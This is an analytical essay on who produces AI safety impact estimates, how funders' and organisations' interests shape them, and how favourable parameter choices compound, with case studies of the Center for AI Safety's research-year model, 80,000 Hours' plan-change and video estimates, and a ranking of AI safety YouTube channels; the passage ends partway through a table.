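# Who produces estimates of AI safety impact, and how their interests shape the numbers

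## What an AI safety impact estimate is and who makes them

An impact estimate is a number for how much good a project did or will do, often divided by its cost. Donors to global health have had such estimates for years, because GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, uses field trials to estimate the cost of saving a life. AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, has only a handful of public estimates. Most come from the organisation that did the work, its funder, or advocates for the cause. All of them have reason to prefer one answer to another, and a reasonable person could set many of the inputs high or low.

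### What the number stands for

A donor would like to know how much safer the world gets for a given sum. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for just that on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to give where a dollar does the most good. By how much, say, would $10 million to a given organisation lower the risk of human extinction from AI by 2035? Michael Dickens, who often writes there about where to donate, replied that nobody can answer with anything like GiveWell's rigour. A very rough answer is possible, he wrote, but its author would have to make up inputs that readers would dispute, and changing the inputs would change the result radically. (He still thinks people should do more of it.)

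The impact of AI safety work is hard to measure partly because the hoped-for result is a catastrophe that does not happen, and history runs only once. Suppose a project cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%. If the catastrophe never comes, that is almost equally consistent with the project having worked and with it having been useless. A malaria programme can compare thousands of children who slept under nets with thousands who did not. It also has more time. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before she moved to AI safety grantmaking, noted in the same thread that one trial behind GiveWell's figures took, to her knowledge, eight years from start to publication. A line of AI research can become popular and then fall out of favour in less time than that.

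So estimators count more immediate outputs, such as researchers trained, papers written or minutes of video watched. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built its models around the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of research weighted for the researcher's ability and the work's relevance. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked AI safety video channels by the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which is a minute watched, weighted for the audience, the clarity of the message and the message's agreement with the evaluator's aims. Each unit allows comparisons between similar projects, but comparing a training course with a video channel requires an exchange rate between the units, which mostly reflects a belief about where the danger from AI lies and who could avert it. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in Trazzi's thread that an estimate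 might still be useful if the estimator first stated a worldview and then worked out what another million dollars would do if that worldview were right.

### The common form

Most estimates of this kind combine the same four quantities:

cost-effectiveness = (effect × share due to the project × value per unit) ÷ cost

In an invented example, a summer course costs $200,000, and ten of its students go on to do safety research for three years each, so the effect is 30 research years. Seven of the ten would have entered the field anyway, so the share attributable to the course is 0.3, or 9 years. The estimator thinks the students' topics are half as relevant as some reference topic, so each year counts for 0.5, leaving 4.5 weighted years. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 22.5 weighted research years per million dollars.

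The share is the hardest of the four to estimate. It stands for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project, and nobody observes the second of these. The organiser can ask the students what they would have done otherwise, but their answers are guesses too. If only four of the ten would have come anyway, the share is 0.6 and the course's estimated impact doubles.

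Even the cost used in an impact estimate can be disputed. Dickens built a quick model that compared AnimalHarmBench, a test of how language models handle harm to animals, with conventional animal advocacy. Artūrs Kaņepājs, who worked on the benchmark, replied that it had cost about $30,000, mostly the contributors' time. That was about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed, and using it would make the benchmark's estimated cost-effectiveness ten times higher. His figure left out earlier work and later costs, including what AI companies might spend to adopt the test, which he thought could be large but did not belong in the comparison. He may well be right on every point, but he had a stake in the answer as well as the best information. A reader outside the project can hardly tell how much of the difference comes from his better information and how much from a favourable choice of which costs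 to count.

### Four kinds of estimator

An interested estimator is a person or body that gains money, standing or self-respect if the estimate is high, or if a rival's is low. The clearest example is an organisation that produces a self-estimate, meaning an estimate of the impact of its own work. A high number attracts grants and applicants and reassures staff that their years there were worthwhile, while a low one may lead to them losing their jobs. Self-estimates are still useful, because the organisation holds records that nobody else has.

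Advocates usually have less money at stake. They gain when their cause looks urgent and cheap to advance, and some also gain when a competing approach looks worthless. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, publicly accused Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. Whether or not the accusation is true, neither party alone would be a reliable source for an estimate of the other's impact.

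Before making a grant, a funder has good reason to be strict, because an inflated estimate wastes its own money. Once the grant is made, a high estimate makes the decision look right and helps attract other donors. Fees can also influence evaluators. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators advise several donors at once, charges 5% on top of grants, and that 2% goes to the evaluators. As a group, the evaluators therefore earn more when donors give more. The platform waived its fees on money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund, some of whose managers also took part in the round. *Closing the LTFF* explains that this was to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest.

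An independent estimate comes from someone whose pay, funding and standing do not depend on the result. Such a person has no incentive to inflate the number, but may also have little incentive to produce one. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, remarked in Trazzi's thread that it takes thick skin to publish criticism in a tight-knit field. Outsiders also need cooperation from the organisations they assess. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes an attempt to assess, on donors' behalf, organisations that choose grants to reduce global catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can approached eight, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. When people without a stake are scarce, an alternative is adversarial estimation, in which people with opposed views or interests test an estimate or produce one together.

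In practice the roles overlap. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors and 331 grants totalling $5.1 million. One regrantor, Lauren Mangla, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. She was right to disclose this, but in a field this small, few people know enough to judge a project and have no tie to it.

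### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the dominant funder of AI safety. The figures below come from Manifund, which updated them on 1 November 2026 and says they are often best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Whose money | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder | 409 | 1,000 |
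| OpenAI Foundation | a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Manifund | donors on its public platform | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | donors to EA Funds | 1.2 | 4 |
| Seven others | various | about 55 | about 326 |

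Some money appears in two rows, and two of the smaller funders have no 2025 figure. Taken at face value, the table shows Coefficient's share of the total falling from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but this fall is uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November, so its $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Coefficient's growth is better documented. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, using a narrower definition than Manifund's, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. One grant, $160 million to a new research organisation named Resolution, is about two and a half times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main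 round.

The other funders are also less separate from Coefficient than a table suggests. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63.1 million in that round, and he also funds Lightcone Commons. Coefficient also advises people whose money it does not control. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they work with dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Judgement about what works may therefore be more concentrated than the money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, closed in August 2026, and its successor began with a seed grant of around $0.9 million.

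*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving's position across the causes it funds to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, though it grants that AI safety has more alternative funders than some of the others. The comparison seems fair for an individual grantee. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two general-support grants for October 2026 on its *Support us* page: $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about a fiftieth as much. In 2025 Coefficient acknowledged that it and its main donors held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. An organisation's estimate of its own impact therefore has, in effect, one reader who matters, and an outsider who criticises Coefficient's grants is criticising the most likely source of their own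 next contract.

New donors from the AI companies could loosen this. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate of about $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matching. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety rather than causes such as global health, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

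These donors would have their own conflict of interest, since some of the groups they might fund exist to judge their employer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch accepts money from AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. The older funding also carries a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson has said that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit personally. Since October 2026, Coefficient's default has been to donate any equity it acquires in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

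### Error, deceit, motive and selection

An estimator can have an interest in the result without lying about it, and confusing the two causes much bad feeling. In the summer course example above, a deliberate misstatement would be reporting 30 research years when the records show 20. An auditor with access to the records can catch this. A random error would be the organiser guessing in good faith that seven students would have entered the field anyway, when the true number is six or eight. Random errors raise the result about as often as they lower it, so they tend to cancel out over many estimates.

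Bias from motivated reasoning does not average out, and an audit may miss it because the estimator believes the number and can defend every input. The bias enters through motivated parameter choice, which means picking the favourable value, often unknowingly, wherever several values are defensible. For example, the estimator may have to decide whether the share was 0.3 or 0.6, or whether to count the organiser's own salary as a cost. No single choice proves bias, but it may show when the choices keep leaning in the same direction.

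A selection effect is a distortion that arises because only some people make estimates, or because the public sees only some of them. It can occur even when no estimator is biased. Suppose ten courses each deliver 20 weighted research years per million dollars. Five organisers honestly estimate 10, and the other five honestly estimate 30. If those with the low estimates don't publish them, the published average is 30, which is 50% above the true value, and checking each published estimate for honesty would not correct it.

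### The main public estimates

The public record fits in a small table. It includes the two sets of estimates behind the research year and the viewer-minute. Participants in Trazzi's thread also pointed to Dickens's benchmark model, cost-effectiveness models that the forecaster Nuño Sempere made in 2021, and an evaluation of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by SoGive, a British charity analyst. The table omits a yearly comparison of AI safety charities by a writer known as Larks, which ended in 2021, because it contained no concrete measure of impact. "None named" means nobody in the thread mentioned a payer.

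| Author | Payer | Subject | Year | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | the Center itself | training, prize and conference programmes, several of them its own | 2023 | quality-adjusted research years per $1 million |
| Abramovitch and Chen | Manifund, which also funds some video makers | AI safety video channels | 2025 | quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar |
| Sempere | none named | organisations concerned with the long-term future | 2021 | rough cost-effectiveness |
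| SoGive | none named | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | by 2025 | rough cost-effectiveness |
| Dickens | none named | AnimalHarmBench against conventional animal advocacy | 2025 | improvement in a future AI's values towards animals, per dollar |

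## How favourable parameter choices add up when organisations judge themselves

In the 1990s a researcher consulted for a startup that was developing a medical device, and published an analysis of the device's cost-effectiveness. The company paid him well and gave him trips to nice places, but it never pressed him about the result, and his contract let him publish without showing the company first. About a decade after the relationship ended, he reread the article and saw that he had shaded virtually every decision slightly in the device's favour. His base case was closer to a best case. The peer reviewers had missed this because each number was reasonable on its own, and he had missed it because he thought at the time that he was being objective.

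He told the story years later in a blog comment, and outsiders can't check it. But the mechanism he described doesn't need much evidence, because it is mostly arithmetic.

### Why small tilts grow

Suppose an estimate comes from multiplying eight numbers together, and the estimator sets each of them 20% too high. The estimate will be 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, times the true value. If a second estimator is just as inaccurate but has no preference, each number is as likely to be too low by a factor of 1.2 as too high. Some of the errors then cancel, and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7, in either direction.

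Logarithms show why, because they turn a product into a sum:

log(estimate ÷ truth) = log(error in factor 1) + ... + log(error in factor 8)

Each 20% tilt adds 0.18 to the sum (using natural logarithms), so eight of them add 1.46, which corresponds to a factor of 4.3. Random errors either add or subtract 0.18, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms. For eight terms it is 0.18 × √8, or about 0.52, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7. The estimator with random errors will be within a factor of 1.44 of the truth 71% of the time, and will overshoot by the full 4.3 only once in 256 estimates. With sixteen factors, the tilted estimate is 18 times too high while the random one is typically wrong by a factor of 2.1, so a longer model can be less accurate even though it looks more careful.

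The 20% is only an illustration, and real models don't just multiply factors together. Shading one item that makes up a tenth of the budget, for example, barely changes the total cost. Choices can also lean the same way for an innocent reason. Someone who believes a research topic is vital will rate several inputs highly because of that belief, whoever pays their salary. Still, a reviewer who accepts any input within, say, 50% of their own guess will accept all eight tilted factors, so to catch the tilt they have to check which way each choice leans. Careful re-examination later can also help reveal a tilt, because it should mostly lower a tilted estimate, but should raise an estimate with random errors about as often as it lowers it.

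### Where a self-estimator has room to choose

The counterfactual leaves the most room for favourable choices, since nobody observes it. A closely related choice is how to divide credit among several contributors. Suppose a student became a safety researcher because of a careers adviser's introduction, a training course and a grant, and would have given up if any one of these had been missing. The adviser, the course organisers and the funder can each truthfully claim that the student would not have become a researcher without them. If each counts the whole career, a donor who adds up their reports will count three researchers instead of one. Splitting the credit avoids this, but there is no agreed way to split it, and each contributor has a reason to prefer a rule that gives it more.

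Estimators must also decide how long an effect lasts. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. In 2015 it estimated its own impact by assuming that 5% of members would stop giving each year and discounting future gifts by 3.5% a year, a rate taken from British government guidance. This makes a pledge of $1,000 a year worth about $12,000 today. Other organisations in the same community were using discount rates of 10–20% at the time. If the dropout rate and the discount rate are both 10%, the pledge is worth about $5,000. Neither original figure was absurd, though the 5% turned out to be too optimistic.

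The 5% had a subtler problem, which can arise even when membership records are accurate. People who would have donated anyway are probably also the least likely to stop. If half the members never leave, and the other half, whom the pledge persuaded, leave at 10% a year, the average is 5%. But the organisation can only take credit for the persuaded half, and applying the average to them doubles their expected time as donors from ten years to twenty.

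The easiest cost to leave out is unpaid time. If a course spends $50,000 in cash, and its volunteers give 1,000 hours that they could have sold for $50 each, counting those hours halves its cost-effectiveness. Harm is also easy to leave out, since people who took bad advice have little reason to fill in the adviser's survey. *Our mistakes*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, describes one case of possible harm. In a call before 2019, an adviser was too sanguine about the risks of some biology research. The person advised published the research and later regretted it, because it might contribute to the groundwork for dangerous technologies. Putting a number on such a case is much harder than counting it as zero.

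The two remaining choices, how to weight quality and which project to compare with, matter a lot in the most detailed public model of AI safety programmes.

### The Center for AI Safety's research years

The Center for AI Safety commissioned its models to help it choose between programmes that draw people into safety research. It published them in 2023, with the code. The quality-adjusted research year has a precise definition. It is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. For other people and topics the modellers applied weights:

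research years per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. The modellers calculated the integral with and without the programme, took the difference, multiplied it by the number of participants and divided by the cost. Participants and cost bring the number of quantities to nine. If the modellers had skewed each one enough to raise the result by 20%, the final result would be about five times too high.

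The model is even more sensitive to its inputs when it subtracts one from another. One programme it assessed was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition at a large machine learning conference for finding hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model. The modellers assumed that the average relevance of the researchers' topics would be 5.05 without the prize and 5.15 after it, and the long-run benefit is the gap of 0.10. If the second figure should have been 5.13, an error of less than half a per cent would overstate the benefit by a quarter, and nobody can judge the relevance of other people's future research that precisely.

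The Center's staff decided how relevant each topic was. The modellers asked practitioners who had worked with the programmes how participants' topics had shifted. They acknowledged that most of these inputs were second-hand, came from "a short moment of thought", and were then adjusted ad hoc for consistency. They also said that their method for estimating relevance was not robust, and recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

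| Programme | Cost, $ | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | 5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| *Hypothetical prize on power aversion* | 50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| *Hypothetical cheaper workshop* | 35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | 110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 50,000 | 17 | 340 |
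| *Baseline: fund a scientist for one year* | 500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | 350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Baseline: fund a PhD student for five years* | 250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| The Center's summer course for undergraduates | 330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Some of this looks unlike self-promotion. The Center's own summer course came second from last. The Atlas Fellowship, run by outsiders, came last, but its organisers had been too busy to discuss the inputs, and the modellers say they leaned towards optimism on outside programmes to compensate. (The Center had already discontinued the summer course, so a low score for it cost less than a low score for a running programme would have. And Atlas had other aims, which the unit doesn't count.)

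The estimate for the social event is harder to accept. Anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes counted as an attendee. The model assigns each attendee about half a research year, at a cost of roughly $15, which can hardly include the attendees' own time. A reader who went through the code found that this came from an assumption that 103 people had each gained 0.2 units of relevance, and asked where that number came from. The modellers answered that, for the workshop and the social, practitioners had given their beliefs about participants' research before and after. Another reader replied that he still didn't know why the practitioners held those beliefs. He thought the Center could use such a model to turn its intuitions into decisions, but that an outsider learned little from it beyond the intuitions.

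The same code seems to have contained an ordinary mistake. It divided the total gain among 400 attendees but then used an average attendance of about 312. If this was a mistake, it made the Center's own result about a fifth too low. Random errors can lower a result as well as raise it, so a reviewer looking only for bias in the Center's favour might have missed this one.

Readers also questioned the weights for people. The modellers valued a professor at ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student at a tenth of a scientist. Together with an allowance for students' job prospects, these weights raised the social's figure at that stage of the calculation from 34,000 to 77,000, because many professors attended, and cut the prize's figure from 1,800 to 690, because many entrants were engineers. One reader asked what the weights were based on, how the modellers had arrived at differences in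 ability (1.1 for Atlas participants, for example, and 0.9 for the summer course), and which inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys rather than the Center's own views. The modellers said they had given the funded scientist and PhD student a tenfold ability weight, but another reader found every ability set to one in the parameter files. The published baseline does seem to include the tenfold weight, since ten for ability times ten for relevance gives 100, and discounting for time and productivity reduces that to 84.

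That tenfold weight favours the baselines, as does an assumption that funding moves the recipient from a topic of no relevance to one of high relevance. The assumptions about how long benefits last work against them. The model ends the benefit of funding a PhD student when the funding ends, which assumes that five years spent on a safety topic have no influence on what the student does next, yet it counts the benefit of dropping in on a social event for many years. This difference partly explains why all three conference programmes beat both baselines, although the modellers attribute more of the result to the tiny cost per participant.

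The time discount had a surprisingly large effect on the ranking. The modellers treated research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, because early entrants to a fast-growing subfield shape it most, and they considered 30% plausible too. At 20%, one research year now is worth six that start in eight years' time. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value a year now at only 0.23 of one starting in eight years. The adjustments for time, productivity and people leaving the field reduced the result for Atlas, a programme for teenagers, about 70-fold, and the results for the conference programmes about 14-fold. The Center's events for professionals therefore gained a factor of five relative to Atlas. The reason given for the discount is a good one, but it is also one that someone who runs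 events for professionals would easily think of.

The two hypothetical programmes were meant to help with planning. One is a prize for work on power aversion, which means keeping AI systems from seeking power. It differs from the real prize in offering $15,000 less in awards and covering a topic that the Center rates ten times as relevant, and it scores 25 times as high. Nobody ran or entered this prize, so its 490 research years only reflect the Center's opinion about the topic. The modellers warned that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold, so tilts of 20% hardly matter by comparison.

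Once such numbers are public, other people compare their own with them. One writer modelling the training of safety researchers assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and then does ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of research, which makes 333 years per $1 million. He thought this was similar to the Center's result for its summer course, but the Center's final figure was 19. His assumption of ten years is also generous. At a discount of 20% a year, a whole career of full-time research starting today adds up to only about four and a half time-discounted years, so his typical researcher would have to be more than twice as able as the Center's reference scientist, or work on something more than twice as relevant.

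### What people said when someone else asked

Unlike the Center's inputs, at least some of 80,000 Hours' inputs have been checked against an outside measurement. The organisation's annual review for 2018, which was also a fundraising document, counted "plan changes", people who had moved into higher-impact careers at least partly because of its advice. Staff rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 according to how much good they expected the advice to have added. The review reported 1,986 changes rated 1, 133 rated 10, 20 rated 100 and one rated 1,000, for a total of about 6,000 points. The 21 changes rated 100 or 1,000 made up about half of that total. With so much depending on so few cases, random errors are unlikely to average out, and a generous view of a handful of careers can greatly increase the total.

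Staff had already discounted the ratings for the chance that the person would have changed career without their help, either then or later. Depending on the case, the discount was 80% or more, or 20% or less. That is a wide range for a judgement that staff, who have an interest in the result, make case by case. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that if the advice helps someone win a competitive job, the employer would otherwise have hired the runner-up, so the gain is the difference between the two candidates, which may be small.

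The review compared the benefit with the cost in two ways. Donors and researchers in the community typically valued bringing such a person into a top role a few years sooner at $1–3 million. The cost of 100 points was $45,000 plus 0.45 years of staff time. (The review's totals, $3.2 million for about 6,000 points, give a figure closer to $53,000.) Counting only the cash, the benefit was 22 to 67 times the cost. The organisation itself thought a typical 100-point change added at least a year of work about as valuable as its own staff's, which made the benefit a little more than double the cost. Much of the gap between these results depends on what its talented staff would have done if they had worked elsewhere. The review warned that the dollar valuations could well overstate the organisation's impact, and it encouraged donors to make their own assessments.

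Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review, in more detail, what they would have done without the organisation. Some of them described a significantly smaller role for it than the review had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then re-examined its earlier claims and concluded that it had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to change the direction of a career, especially for people with existing ties to the effective altruism community, where others might have helped them to the same job. Five changes that it had rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard. The 2018 review had listed 21 at that level.

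Four choices that each raise an estimate by 20% would together roughly double it, though here most of the factor of two seems to have come from one input, the counterfactual. Cotra's estimate also leaves out errors elsewhere in the calculation. 80,000 Hours found that when it had credited itself with bringing someone into a role sooner, it had not properly subtracted the skills and contacts the person would have gained in the meantime. It had also been confused about how to account for its own staff's alternatives, which probably made its cost-effectiveness look better. Its case studies often sounded more optimistic than intended. But staff had also become stricter over time about what deserved a 10, which made the 2018 count for that group about 20% too low.

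The corrections are mostly downward, as one would expect if the original choices had been too favourable. This is decent evidence of a tilt, though it comes from one organisation, and Cotra spoke to only some of the people. It doesn't show whether anyone acted in bad faith. The staff asked people whether the advice had mattered, and people who were grateful and now worked in the same small community replied that it had. To address the problem, the organisation, which had 12.6 full-time staff at the end of 2018, spent about one staff year over 2019 building new evaluation systems. Under these, it needed much stronger evidence before it could take credit for a change of direction.

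The next round of revisions was more mixed. 80,000 Hours (2021) lowered its estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018–2019 by 20%, but raised the one for 2016–2017. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, but 80,000 Hours made them itself, and nobody appears to have publicly checked the new figures as Cotra did the earlier ones.

### A range that never reaches failure

80,000 Hours began making long videos about AI risk in 2025 for the YouTube channel AI in Context. The first retold *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and the second was about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. That December, the programme's own team published a retrospective that put the total cost at about $160,000 for the first video and $174,000 for the second. Viewers had watched the first for 1.4 million hours and the second for 419,000, and the team gave the cost per hour as $0.11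 and $0.39 respectively.

The team took the strict option on cost by counting the 450 hours of staff time spent on the first video as well as the cash, which came to only about $50,000. Leaving out staff time would have made the video look three times as cheap. The value of an hour's viewing was harder to estimate. Viewers are less likely than readers of the website to be the people 80,000 Hours hopes to reach, and they probably engage less deeply. On the other hand, they are less likely to have found the organisation some other way. The team thought an hour of viewing could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a three-hundredth to a third of an hour of reading.

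Across that range, the cost of the equivalent of one reading hour goes from $0.33 to $33 for the first video, and from about $1.20 to $117 for the second. The team concluded that even at the pessimistic end the cost was towards the low end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile in its other programmes. A conclusion that holds across a hundredfold change in its most doubtful input is more reliable than one based on a single guess, and the team deserves credit for giving the range. But the programme passes at every value in that range, from a third of a reading hour per viewing hour to a three-hundredth. It could fail only if a typical viewing hour were worth almost nothing or did harm, for instance by leaving viewers with a cruder picture of AI risk than they had before. Some commenters under both videos complained of fear-mongering. They may be wrong, but the estimate excludes the possibility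 of harm because its lowest value is positive.

The comparison is also internal. A cheap reading-hour equivalent is good news if reading hours are worth what 80,000 Hours pays for them, and a sceptical donor would want to know whether they are. When someone from a charity that evaluates animal advocacy asked in the comments what the team was evaluating for, the team replied that it had no end measure yet, didn't know how much impact it was having, and regarded this as its biggest open question.

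The same retrospective contains a small example of how scrutiny can become uneven. The author had asked Claude for typical YouTube figures to compare with the organisation's. By that comparison, the share of viewers who clicked "like" was healthy for one video and strong for the other, and she did not question this. The average viewer watched 29% of the first video and 35% of the second, below the supposed norm of 40–50%, and she commented that this norm seemed far too high. She may have been right, since longer videos lose more of their audience and the organisation's other videos had similar figures. But most people check an unwelcome number harder than a welcome one. She printed both the norm and her doubt about it, so readers could see which comparison she had questioned.

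### What insiders have going for them

Cotra could check 80,000 Hours' claims only because the organisation had published an estimate of its own impact and kept a list of its top cases. An outsider using only public information might well have produced a worse estimate.

Explicit models also let readers find the specific assumptions they disagree with. The reader who doubted the half research year per attendee could find the line of code responsible. If the Center had written only that its social events were highly effective, the same belief would have influenced the same decisions, but nobody could have traced it. Leaving out the numbers protects an organisation from embarrassment without removing the bias, and people who treat each error in a published model as a scandal make that protection more attractive.

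A high self-estimate may be accurate. The first AI in Context video got 8.9 million views, when its team had expected 15,000 to 50,000. Projects are sometimes a hundred times better than their alternatives, and a reader who divides every self-estimate by four will still find such a project well ahead. But a series of favourable parameter choices can produce an equally high estimate, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the size of the number alone.

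Favourable parameter choices distort some comparisons less than others. If the same people set the inputs for two of their own programmes and inflate both results by the same factor, the bias cancels when one result is divided by the other. The Center's finding that a cheaper workshop would produce more research per dollar than its actual one depends mostly on how attendance and entries respond to prize money, and hardly at all on how relevant the Center thinks its favourite topics are. Comparing the workshop with the Atlas Fellowship is riskier, because the modellers knew the workshop from the inside and had not discussed the fellowship with its organisers. A donor comparing self-estimates from two different organisations has no reason to expect the biases to cancel, and the comparison will favour the organisation that chose more generous inputs.

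## One ranking calculated by the evaluator and by the evaluated

Donors can seldom compare a project's estimate of its own work with an outsider's estimate in the same unit, but AI safety has at least one case where both are public. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) scored ten video channels that cover AI risk. Michaël Trazzi ran two of them: The Inside View, a YouTube channel of long interviews and documentaries, and its TikTok account, where he mostly posts short clips of other people's interviews. Within a day he disputed the figures and began to offer his own. For the clips, his result works out to about ninety times theirs, even using the cost they insisted on.

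### The formula and the first results

The score is

weighted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

The first three factors give the minutes watched. Abramovitch used a script to collect views and video lengths from YouTube, assumed that viewers watch 33% of a video, and used the creators' own data instead wherever they sent it. He counted unpaid time as a cost, at the creator's usual rate, and subtracted revenue. Subtracting revenue cuts the cost of Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast with sponsors, from $750,000 to $250,000, which triples its score. He admitted that this podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas, since a channel that pays for itself needs no donations.

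Qa stands for the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and typical values should centre on 1 to 10. Qf stands for fidelity, or how well a minute of video gets an important idea across. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1, so someone who values two minutes of a channel as much as one of Miles's gives that channel 0.5. Qm stands for how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants viewers to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Abramovitch called Qm perhaps the most subjective of the three, and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

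AI Species (Drew Spartz's explainer channel) and Cognitive Revolution ranked highest. Abramovitch and Chen put good channels at around 150–300 weighted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube about 8. The choice of baseline raises the channels' scores a little. Abramovitch gave every channel an audience weight of at least 2, partly because its viewers have internet access and free time, and Chen thought that using a random human as the baseline might inflate the scores.

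Counting minutes also has a large effect on the ranking. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, and that short videos scored low because of the choice of unit. Abramovitch was unsure about that trade, but would take 5–6 million hour-long viewings over the 100 million short ones. That makes an hour-long viewing worth 17 to 25 two-minute ones, whereas the formula makes it worth 30. Michael Dickens re-ranked the same data by views per dollar. The minutes in the table below are approximate because they are derived from the ratios he published.

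| Channel | Unweighted minutes per $ | Views per $ |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 360 | 36 |
| AI Species | 350 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 240 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 170 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 140 | 8 |
| The Inside View, YouTube | 60 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 30 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 30 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 20 | 1 |
| The Inside View, TikTok | 18 | 217 |

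Trazzi's clips rank at or near the bottom by minutes and are far ahead by views. They rank fifth by the geometric mean of the two, which Dickens also tried. None of these rankings depends on a quality weight.

### Where a factor of ninety comes from

Trazzi first described the clips' 18 minutes per dollar as quality-adjusted, and later as plain viewer-minutes. The later description must be correct. The evaluators had assumed a cost of $24,000, so 18 minutes per dollar means about 430,000 minutes. That is roughly a tenth of the 4.15 million that Trazzi counted, which fits his complaint that they were off by an order of magnitude. If the 18 already included their quality weight of 0.1, they would have started from 4.3 million minutes and he would have had nothing to correct. The plain figure is also consistent with Dickens's ratios, which give the clips about half as many unweighted minutes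 per dollar as Robert Miles, whom the evaluators put at 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or 31.6 per dollar. The clips' quality-adjusted score was therefore about 1.8.

| Version | Minutes watched | Cost, $ | Minutes per $ | Quality weight | Weighted minutes per $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluators' listing | 430,000 | 24,000 | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
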